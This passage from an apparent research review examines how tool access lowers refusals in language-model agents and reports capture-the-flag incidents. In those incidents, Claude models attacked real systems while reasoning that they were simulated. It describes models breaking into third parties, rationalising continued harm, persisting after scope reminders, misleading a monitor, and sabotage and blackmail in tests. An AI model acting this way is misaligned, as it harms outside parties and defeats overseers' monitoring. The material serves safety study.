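*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful request unchanged and varied the text around it. It tested eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using three wordings of each added instruction. The table gives the average refusal rate and the models where it fell most and least.

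| Text around the request | Average of eight models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92.2% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| System prompt for an agent, but no tools | 94.3% | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to answer in prose | 76.5% | 55.1% | 87.1% |
| The same, with a system prompt that also encourages tool calls | 68.9% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Tools visible, with an instruction to call them | 53.0% | 9.6% | 78.0% |

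Telling a model only that it is an agent had little effect on refusals. Showing it the tools lowered refusals by about 16 percentage points on average, even when the prompt asked for an answer in prose. That is about 40% of the total drop, and instructions to use the tools account for the rest.

The chat figures probably overstate how well these models distinguish harmful requests from benign ones. The requests come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents, and a chat model can't complete them without tools. In ordinary chat, the models also declined 30–82% of the benign requests, often because they lacked the tools. Few refusals of harmful requests gave missing tools as the only reason, but a model that declines so readily would score well on those requests whether or not it detected the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues also scored the two settings differently, using another language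 model to identify refusals in chat but checking for calls to particular functions when tools were present.

Researchers can't fully separate the effect of tools from the effect of wording, because showing a model a tool always means adding a description to the text it reads. This fits the view that an agent is still a text predictor. On that view, tool descriptions make the text resemble transcripts in which an assistant completes its tasks, so a call becomes the more likely continuation. Those who think training on outcomes matters more can argue that reinforcement learning has rewarded models for using tools to finish tasks. Rodríguez and colleagues couldn't tell which stage of training produced the gap. Measuring one model's refusals before and after each stage would help decide between these explanations.

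Neither explanation requires the model to foresee harm. If these models refused mainly because of the effects they expected, making the tools available should have led to more refusals, not fewer. A model might have realised that the tools were simulated and expected no effect, but the experiments didn't test for this.

The models still seem to represent whether a request is harmful when tools are present. Rodríguez and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful from benign requests in chat, and it also separated them with tools present, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91. This is partly expected, because the request contains the same words in both settings. But when the activation along this direction was equally high, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. The difference was largest for the requests that seemed least harmful by this measure. As with the action values in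 the previous section, information can be present in the network without determining what the model does.

### Safety training that uses only chat

If refusals and tool calls were fully separate, teaching a model to refuse in text would not affect its calls. Nawal and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls and none of the harmful requests used in the test.

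The share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell in three models, by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. These models still called the tool for 95–99% of benign requests, so they hadn't just stopped using it. Some harmful requests still led to tool calls, including about half of those given to Llama-3.1-8B.

The other four models provide weaker evidence, because the training also damaged their ordinary tool use. Two stopped calling the tool on benign requests, one repeated tool-call markers, and one called the tool on only 81% of benign requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and their tool could only read pages. Their results show that refusal training in text can carry over to tool calls, but not how often it does or whether it would prevent a payment or a deletion.

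In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments where it learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave more widely, including by attempting sabotage. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well on tests that resembled chat, but it continued to misbehave on agentic tasks.

The two results don't have to conflict. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse the same general kind of request that appeared in the test. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had learned to misbehave while working as a coding agent, and the chat training may have changed its behaviour in conversations but not what it had learned as a coding agent. Chat tests alone could not have shown whether the training had removed the misbehaviour in both settings or only in conversations.

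Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of chat training on misbehaviour depends heavily on what the training contains. Their tests included scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which gave models a goal but no ethical way to achieve it. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar scenarios lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

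They then trained the model on chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The chats contained no tool use, and the model itself had no decision to make, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the agent scenarios. This result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

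Chat training can therefore affect what a model does with tools, if it teaches something relevant to the action. A refusal phrase may apply only to a familiar kind of conversation, while a reason not to deceive or coerce people applies equally to emails the model sends. This explanation fits the results, but Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the better methods work. Their tests also involve harm that a model chooses in pursuit of a goal, whereas the refusal studies involve harm that a user requests.

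Another of their experiments addresses the effect of visible tools. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based safety training, although the tools were never useful for the request. The model then improved faster on the agent scenarios. They describe the gain as substantial in one place and as small but significant in another. Some of it may have come from the system prompts, because they changed at the same time as the tool definitions.

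### Training on actions and newer models

Developers can also train models directly on when to act. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train an agent to plan, check whether the next step is safe, and then act or refuse. The agent can choose to refuse just as it can choose to use a tool. During reinforcement learning, they compare pairs of complete attempts and reward the better one, so training can account for a harmful tool call that wouldn't be apparent from a polite final message. Across three small models, this reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% while preserving or improving performance on benign tasks.

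*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes FATE, a method that turns an agent's own failed attempts into corrected training examples and filters them for safety, usefulness and excessive refusal. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), FATE reduced compliance with harmful requests on AgentHarm from 64–78% to 9–16%, depending on the type of harm. It was less effective against malicious instructions hidden in the data that a tool returns, reducing the success rate of these attacks from 77–88% to 50–59%.

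These methods suit tools whose names and arguments show what a call will do. *Beyond Task Completion* points out that research on safe tool use has mainly studied such tools. A mouse click doesn't show its effect in this way, because the same click can open or delete a file depending on what is on the screen. Training that relies on recognising dangerous calls may therefore transfer poorly to agents that control a computer by clicking.

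The research on internal mechanisms is also limited because it mostly studied models that answered without reasoning first. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), refusal in reasoning models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. When researchers changed the activations but kept the original reasoning, the reasoning partly offset the change. Reasoning written under the changed activations also made the model more compliant, even after the researchers stopped changing the activations. Restoring a refusal signal just before a tool call might therefore be too late if the agent has already decided to make the call while reasoning.

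Newer frontier models seem to refuse harmful agentic requests more reliably, but public results don't show whether the gap between text and tool use has closed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity tests of its coding agent much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, though it also refused legitimate requests more often. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Neither comparison includes the same requests made in chat, so neither measures the gap. A high refusal rate also does little to rule out harm that a model causes while carrying out a task it has good reason to accept, as happened in the cybersecurity incidents covered in the next section.

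## How models act when told that a real environment is simulated

If a model chooses commands for their effects, its choice should depend on whether those effects are real. Breaking into a simulated server harms nobody, but breaking into a real one on the internet can harm many people, even if the two sessions produce much the same text. The closest thing to a natural test of this is a set of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. In each, the prompt told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model attacked real systems.

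### The four incidents

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company. In these exercises, a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The prompts didn't state which systems were in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products, as is usual in such tests. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic counts seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

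| Model | What it did | What its reasoning stated about the target | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the exercise shut it down, looked for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It declared the company out of scope |
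| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, failed to abort the task and broke into a third party's system | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe.

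The incidents alone don't allow a fair comparison, because the models had different tasks. Most of the evidence comes from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through a recorded run, often after editing the text, and observed what it did next. This lets researchers measure separately how evidence in the context affects what a model states and what it does. Language models classified most of the outputs, so differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

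### What Claude Mythos 5 stated about its environment

Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered whether the software repository was real. It reasoned that if it was, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable, but it concluded that it was in a simulation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), one of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

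Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing each tool output from the run to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions (three times). It described the outputs as simulated for 72% and did not address the question for the other 27%.

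The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the separate instances were answering a direct question, while the original reasoning was spontaneous. The original prompt also included a statement that there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

But that statement should have lost influence as evidence accumulated. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that its environment is simulated, and each tool output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the outputs are independent, seven of them change the odds of a real environment from 1:99 to

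$$2^7 : 99 = 128 : 99$$

which is a probability of about 56%. Real outputs are less independent than this, since a good enough replica of the internet would produce all of them. Even so, the model's statements should have moved towards "real".

Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It jumped to about 40% after the harness condensed the earlier text for a second time, which suggests that the accumulated history had been keeping it down. However, the share had fallen after the first condensation.

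The answers also depended on factors unrelated to whether the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question included a promise that operators would not read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. In 56% of the cases where it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of them. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead.

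A chance of 5% would not have justified continuing anyway. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $H$ the harm if it is, and $G$ the value of solving the exercise. Going ahead makes sense only if

$$G > pH$$

Lowering $p$ from 5% to 2% changes the decision only if the harm is between 20 and 50 times the value of the exercise. An attack on strangers' computers probably does more harm than that.

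### What changed its actions

Anthropic next edited the evidence at two points in the run, before the model had done anything harmful and when it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers added details typical of either real or fake servers, such as certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

At the later point, evidence of a real environment made the model more likely to mention in its reasoning that the target might be real. It did so in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whether the added evidence was real or fake, or no evidence was added. At the earlier point, it acted outside the exercise in about 74% to 89% of runs, with no significant difference between the conditions. In one run, the model noted that the repository looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and wrote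 that it was "proceeding regardless".

A much plainer edit had a large effect. Anthropic added one line to a tool output, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation or a replica. With this line added, the model never tried to publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

These results suggest that the model's actions depended on whether it had concluded that the target was real, and hardly at all on how likely this seemed. A planner that weighed $pH$ against $G$ should become more cautious as $p$ rises, but Mythos 5 seems to have needed a statement that excluded a simulation entirely. The certificate details could have come from an elaborate replica, which the added line ruled out.

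Anthropic also tested a reminder in the user's turn that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others.

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model continues a course of action because it has already begun it. This would fit the earlier evidence that models condition on their own past actions. But an instruction might also become less effective because other text follows it. Filling the gap with harmless turns would help to separate these explanations. If the reminder still worked after three of them, the attack itself would be the more likely cause of the decline.

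### Weak evidence from the model's activations

Two interpretability methods gave some indication that Mythos 5 represented doubt that didn't appear in its written output. One compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a particular word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" or "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

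The other method, a natural language autoencoder, translates activations into a paragraph in ordinary language. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the translation indicated that something was real. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the translation described a real page that had loaded.

These translations can contain invented details. "Real" might also mean only that a page had loaded properly, so it would help to know how often the word appears when an environment is simulated. Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in answers where the model called its actions harmless, and found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 (4%). One such sign would be a translation that describes the model as building a justification for continuing. As Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument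 that its actions were harmless, so the translation may just describe the text.

Anthropic regards the activation results as inconclusive by themselves. The results don't establish whether the model represented the environment as real, and they don't show that such a representation affected its actions.

### The model that stopped and the model that assumed permission

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, investigated the question much more seriously. After the exercise shut down the model's target, the model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. Some of the evidence was misleading. For example, a well-known public storage location was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet.

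It too interpreted the evidence differently in context. Separate instances judged 66% of the observations to be signs of a real system, while the model judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the environment was simulated, so the conclusion was not a rare mistake.

Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic resampled the run from that point to see whether the model would reliably stop, and counted the runs in which it stopped within ten actions.

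| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning made to state that the environment was simulated | 0% |
| Neutral text added to the reasoning | 14% |
| Reasoning made to state that the target was real | 100% |

Stopping in the original run was therefore partly luck. Anthropic notes that a small chance of stopping could still add up. If the chance were 5.5% in every block of ten actions, independently of the others, the model would stop within 100 actions with probability

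$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 43\%$$

If the decisions are strongly correlated, though, a model that doesn't stop early may never stop.

The last row of the table is good evidence that what a model states can control what it does, because the researchers wrote the statement. The fair comparison is with neutral text, since adding any text seems to have made stopping more likely. The effect is still large against that baseline, and it matches how Mythos 5 responded to the line stating that its host was live.

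The model was also willing to give up when Anthropic added an instruction that it could stop without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. It stopped in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was down, and in 40% of runs within ten turns of the point where it had deliberated about whether the internet was real. When researchers showed it only clear evidence that its surroundings were real, in another experiment, it attacked nothing but always went on to look for simulated targets.

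Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It treated the target company as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site from the exercise network and the name matched. In its reasoning, it described the site as a real website with real users, and when Anthropic asked whether the company was real, it answered "yes" 89% of the time. But when asked whether the model had permission, it also answered "yes" 75% of the time. In resampled runs, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

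Further evidence that the company was real, a registration record for a business several years old, made almost no difference. The model interacted with the site in 67% of runs with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a note from the operator forbidding access lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7's behavior therefore depended on permission, and checking whether it knew its target was real would have missed the problem.

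When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had authorised the attack, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had not had permission. The question was leading, so the answers don't show that the model knew this during the attack.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as honest mistakes. The models had false information about their environment and followed the exercise's instructions, so they attacked real systems that they mistook for simulated ones. Anthropic called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was also somewhat encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of those involved, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

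Outside critics objected that Anthropic had inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what determines an action. They suggested inserting contrary statements into the reasoning, examining the activations, and running different models from the same point in the same transcript. They also doubted that the internal model deserved much credit for stopping, since it had already scanned about 9,000 targets.

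By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open how much the models had known. The September assessment withdrew the July account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. By then it had run experiments much like those the critics had proposed, which showed that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed and that the internal model usually didn't stop.

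Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate investigation with access to transcripts and staff. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is not part of that investigation and is based only on the Risk Report. The experiments on the incidents are therefore Anthropic's own, although it has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis.

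### Error, bias, persistence or indifference

Sincere error is part of the explanation. The prompts were false, and many of Anthropic's training environments really are simulations, so a model that is unsure may have learned to expect one. A sincerely mistaken agent would also stop after an unambiguous statement. But sincere error doesn't explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm less often as the evidence accumulated, or why its answer depended on who would read it. It also doesn't explain the behavior of Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real.

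Models have also behaved this way without a false prompt. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a security exercise and deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also behaved this way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

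Biased reasoning explains the statements better. This explanation doesn't require deliberate deception, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Training also seems to affect the bias. Anthropic had excluded some environments that teach models to accept failure from the final version of Mythos 5, partly because users were likely to prefer the result. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with more of these environments. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, was about 2.8 in that version and 4.1 in the released model. If Mythos 5 had merely drawn reasonable conclusions from misleading evidence, this training should have made less difference.

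The bias matters even if no one can say what the model believed. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

Persistence explains more of the actions than either error or bias does. It accounts for the actions of Opus 4.7, which had no mistaken belief about reality to protect, and it fits the fading reminders. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort after breaking its target, but the harness's abort command didn't work, and the model tried to abort seven more times during the run. The internal model was ready to use an exit that worked. Together, these two cases suggest that some of the persistence came from exercises that offered no way to stop.

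Complete indifference to whether the environment is real is the hardest explanation to defend. An indifferent model would have no reason to abandon its plan after one line about a live host, or to look for a simulated alternative. Mythos 5 did note five times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, and adding realistic details didn't change its actions. However, it made none of these remarks while considering a harmful action. A weaker form of indifference is more plausible, in which the model avoids harm it has accepted as real but gives little weight to harm that is only possible.

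The evidence best fits a combination of persistence and bias. The models persisted with the task, and their interpretation of what they saw shifted to let them continue. This doesn't establish whether they were planning for text or for effects. Someone who sees the agent as a simulator could reply that the prompt began a story about a contestant in a simulated exercise, and that the plain statement about a live host changed the story. Either way, a description of the world in the text influenced the models' actions much more than the signs in their tool results that the environment was real.

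### Other models that suspect a test

Researchers had previously worried mostly about the opposite problem, that models behave better when they suspect a test. In the 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which introduced the blackmail scenario described earlier, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail much more often when it treated the scenario as real in its reasoning than when it called the scenario a test. That result was a correlation, but *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a more direct experiment, in which researchers removed the reasoning about being evaluated and covert misbehaviour increased.

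Newer results show that models may behave better or worse when they suspect a scenario isn't real. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave Gemini scenarios that tempted it to falsify data, cheat at a guessing game or blackmail someone. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described the situation as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Sometimes it mentioned a safety test and misbehaved anyway, in one case after calling the scenario a clever puzzle.

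The team stresses that this doesn't show that the description caused the behaviour, since a model could choose an action first and then describe its situation to fit. But the pattern would explain how suspicion reduces blackmail in one model and accompanies an attack in another. A model that thinks it is in a safety test has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks it is in a capture-the-flag exercise has a reason to break in.

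Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment in a fictional AI laboratory about as often when it voiced a suspicion of being tested as when it didn't. The model objected to the experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. There were too few runs to rule out a substantial effect.

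Anthropic found a stronger association in its own replications. It built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran models on it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run by Mythos 5, it had already described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. It usually described the whole environment this way, but in 24% of these runs it treated the systems as real and the people or organisations on them as bots or actors. The two newer models also took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

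In these replications, unlike the incidents, that statement was true, so the rates don't measure how often the newer models would make the same judgement about a real system. Anthropic also placed the models in the original transcripts, just before the harmful actions. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 never went ahead on the next turn, Mythos 5.1 did about 15% of the time, and Mythos 5 did about 77% of the time. But in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 nearly always continued the attack, so the improvement depends on the situation.

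Anthropic now advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not the model has access, but if the claim is false, a model can interpret every sign of a connection as part of the simulation. Wording alone is unlikely to be enough, because the reminder that lost much of its effect within three turns was also an instruction. Anthropic also asks evaluators to verify that the environment is sealed before each test and to run a monitor that can end the test if the model goes beyond the test's scope.

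## Safety arguments that a predictor has no means or motive to act

Before most language models had tools, two arguments suggested that a system that only predicts would be safe however capable it became. The first was that it has no means to act, because it only answers questions and people decide what to do with the answers. The second was that it has no motive to act, because its training never rewarded it for changing the world. The first argument no longer applies once the model can run commands in a shell. The second depends on how developers trained the model, so it can still hold for a model with a shell but fail once they train the model on the results of its actions.

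### An oracle that only answers questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines Oracle AI, a design that does nothing except answer questions. The argument for its safety depends on answers being the system's only output and on a person judging each answer before acting on it. The argument therefore requires a model that can output only text, however developers trained it.

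Armstrong and his co-authors, who developed the idea of an oracle, did not think that restricting an AI to answering questions was enough to make it safe, and found that an oracle is still hard to control. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warns that most oracles would have a motive to gain control by manipulating users through their answers, so safety depends heavily on the person who reads them.

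A harness makes the first premise false. Developers can keep a version of the second by asking the user to approve each command, but users approve nearly all of them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figure at the time, 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

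Users could be right to approve most commands, since most are safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with this classifier, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is still very large.

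Many commands also run without anyone reviewing them. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. Since August, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have used the classifier by default. The user has to approve commands only if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

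A second model, a classifier, now does most of the reviewing, and it can also fail. Even after Anthropic improved it, it missed 7% of synthetic attacks in tests by Apollo Research, a safety company. These attacks were designed to find its weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But one model's reasoning can mislead another, as happened when a monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

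Human review may work better when there are fewer decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, although this may often be because they want a different design, not because they see a danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Requiring approval can help prevent harm from a few important actions, but the evidence gives little reason to rely on it for hundreds of routine ones.

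### A loss that does not reward changing the world

The argument about motive, often known as the myopia argument, starts from the pretraining loss. It has three premises:

- The training text exists before the model produces any output.
- The loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to each true token.
- A model doesn't acquire an aim that training never rewarded.

This argument requires a model whose training signal comes only from text. It allows the model to plan for later words, because those are also fixed in the training text.

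Calculus shows what the training leaves out. Suppose a model gives an event the probability $p$, and publishing this forecast makes the event's true probability $g(p)$. If the true probability is $q$, the expected log loss is

$$\ell(p,q) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and the effect of changing the forecast is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,\ell(p,g(p)) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial q}\,g'(p)$$

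The first term rewards moving the forecast towards the truth, and the second rewards making the event easier to forecast. Training on recorded text uses only the first term, because the outcome is already recorded.

Giving a pretrained model access to a shell doesn't reward it for the effects of its outputs, but training it on outcomes does. The myopia argument therefore still applies to a purely pretrained model with tools, but not to agents that developers train to complete tasks.

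Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a reward for changing the world can also come from outside the loss. Their learner had to predict two random numbers at each step. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number made the other constant on the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary gradient training did not teach the learner to do this, because moving the prediction away from zero only increased the current loss.

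The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners could then exploit the opportunity at high rates, although the loss function was the same. The replacement step compares learners after their predictions have had effects, so it can favour those that made their own future easier to predict. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also changed users' interests faster and further.

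Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the news service. A company that releases several versions of a language model and keeps the one with the best results would be running a similar selection process, even if it trained each version only on fixed text.

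The third premise was doubtful even before language models were used as agents, because pretraining can teach a model to write like a character with goals without ever rewarding the model for achieving them.

### When a forecast changes what happens

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people act on the answers of a general prediction machine, and the characters argue about whether it will start to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) treats such problems mathematically and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a poor credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes insolvency more likely, as a passage quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* explains.

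*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) defines two ways to assess a forecast that influences the outcomes it predicts, using a general loss. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have had a lower loss on the outcomes it produced. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would have a lower loss when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce.

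Suppose a charity's appeal has a 5% chance of reaching its target if the published forecast is below one half, because donors give up on it, and an 80% chance otherwise. A forecast of 0.05 is then accurate, but so is a forecast of 0.8. Their expected log losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell(0.05,\,0.05) &= -0.05\ln 0.05-0.95\ln 0.95\approx 0.20\\
\ell(0.8,\,0.8) &= -0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2\approx 0.50
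\end{aligned}$$

The forecasts of 0.05 and 0.80 are both stable, but only 0.05 is optimal. A system that selects for accuracy will therefore favour the world where the appeal usually fails. This holds even if the system has no goal of harming the charity, because a 5% chance of success leaves less uncertainty than an 80% chance.

A system's final forecast depends on how it is trained. If developers refit it every year to the previous year's results, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.8, and a first forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.05, without any comparison of the losses at 0.8 and 0.05. If developers instead publish several versions' forecasts and keep the version with the lowest loss, they do compare those losses, which favours 0.05.

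A no-regret algorithm is one whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that when such algorithms learn from this kind of feedback, they converge to a stable equilibrium, possibly one that randomises between models, however people respond to the predictions. Farina and Perdomo think this helps explain why common methods such as gradient descent don't usually cause runaway feedback. But a system with no motive to steer can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, and a stable forecast can be harmful, as with the charity's 0.05.

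A system that maximises its score may not be honest. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects once it is published. The optimal forecast in the charity example is honest because small changes to the forecast don't affect donors, but optimal forecasts are almost never honest when outcomes respond smoothly to them.

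In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run with probability $p$, and readers' reactions make the true probability

$$g(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. But the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 0.97, which makes the true probability about 0.94. Its expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.33 for an honest forecast of 0.1. A system that chose its forecast to minimize this loss would therefore exaggerate the danger and probably cause the bank run.

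For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the optimal forecast as close to honest as desired, provided the forecast has limited influence. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a predictor could find self-fulfilling forecasts without being aware of itself, because a rough model of itself from the outside could be enough. If a predictor has learned only that a certain machine's forecasts come true, it might estimate an outcome by working out which forecast from that machine would come true. This shows how self-fulfilling forecasts could arise, but not that training on fixed text would favour them.

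*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a test for whether a language model favors predictable outcomes. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model names simpler experiments only when researchers say they will follow its answer, it may favor predictable outcomes, but it may also just predict that people can't carry out complicated instructions.

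Tool calls are an extreme case of performative prediction, because the harness makes the prediction come true by executing the predicted command. Training on fixed text doesn't reward the model for influencing what it predicts, but some agent training does, for example through the forecast rewards in *Internalizing the Future*.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

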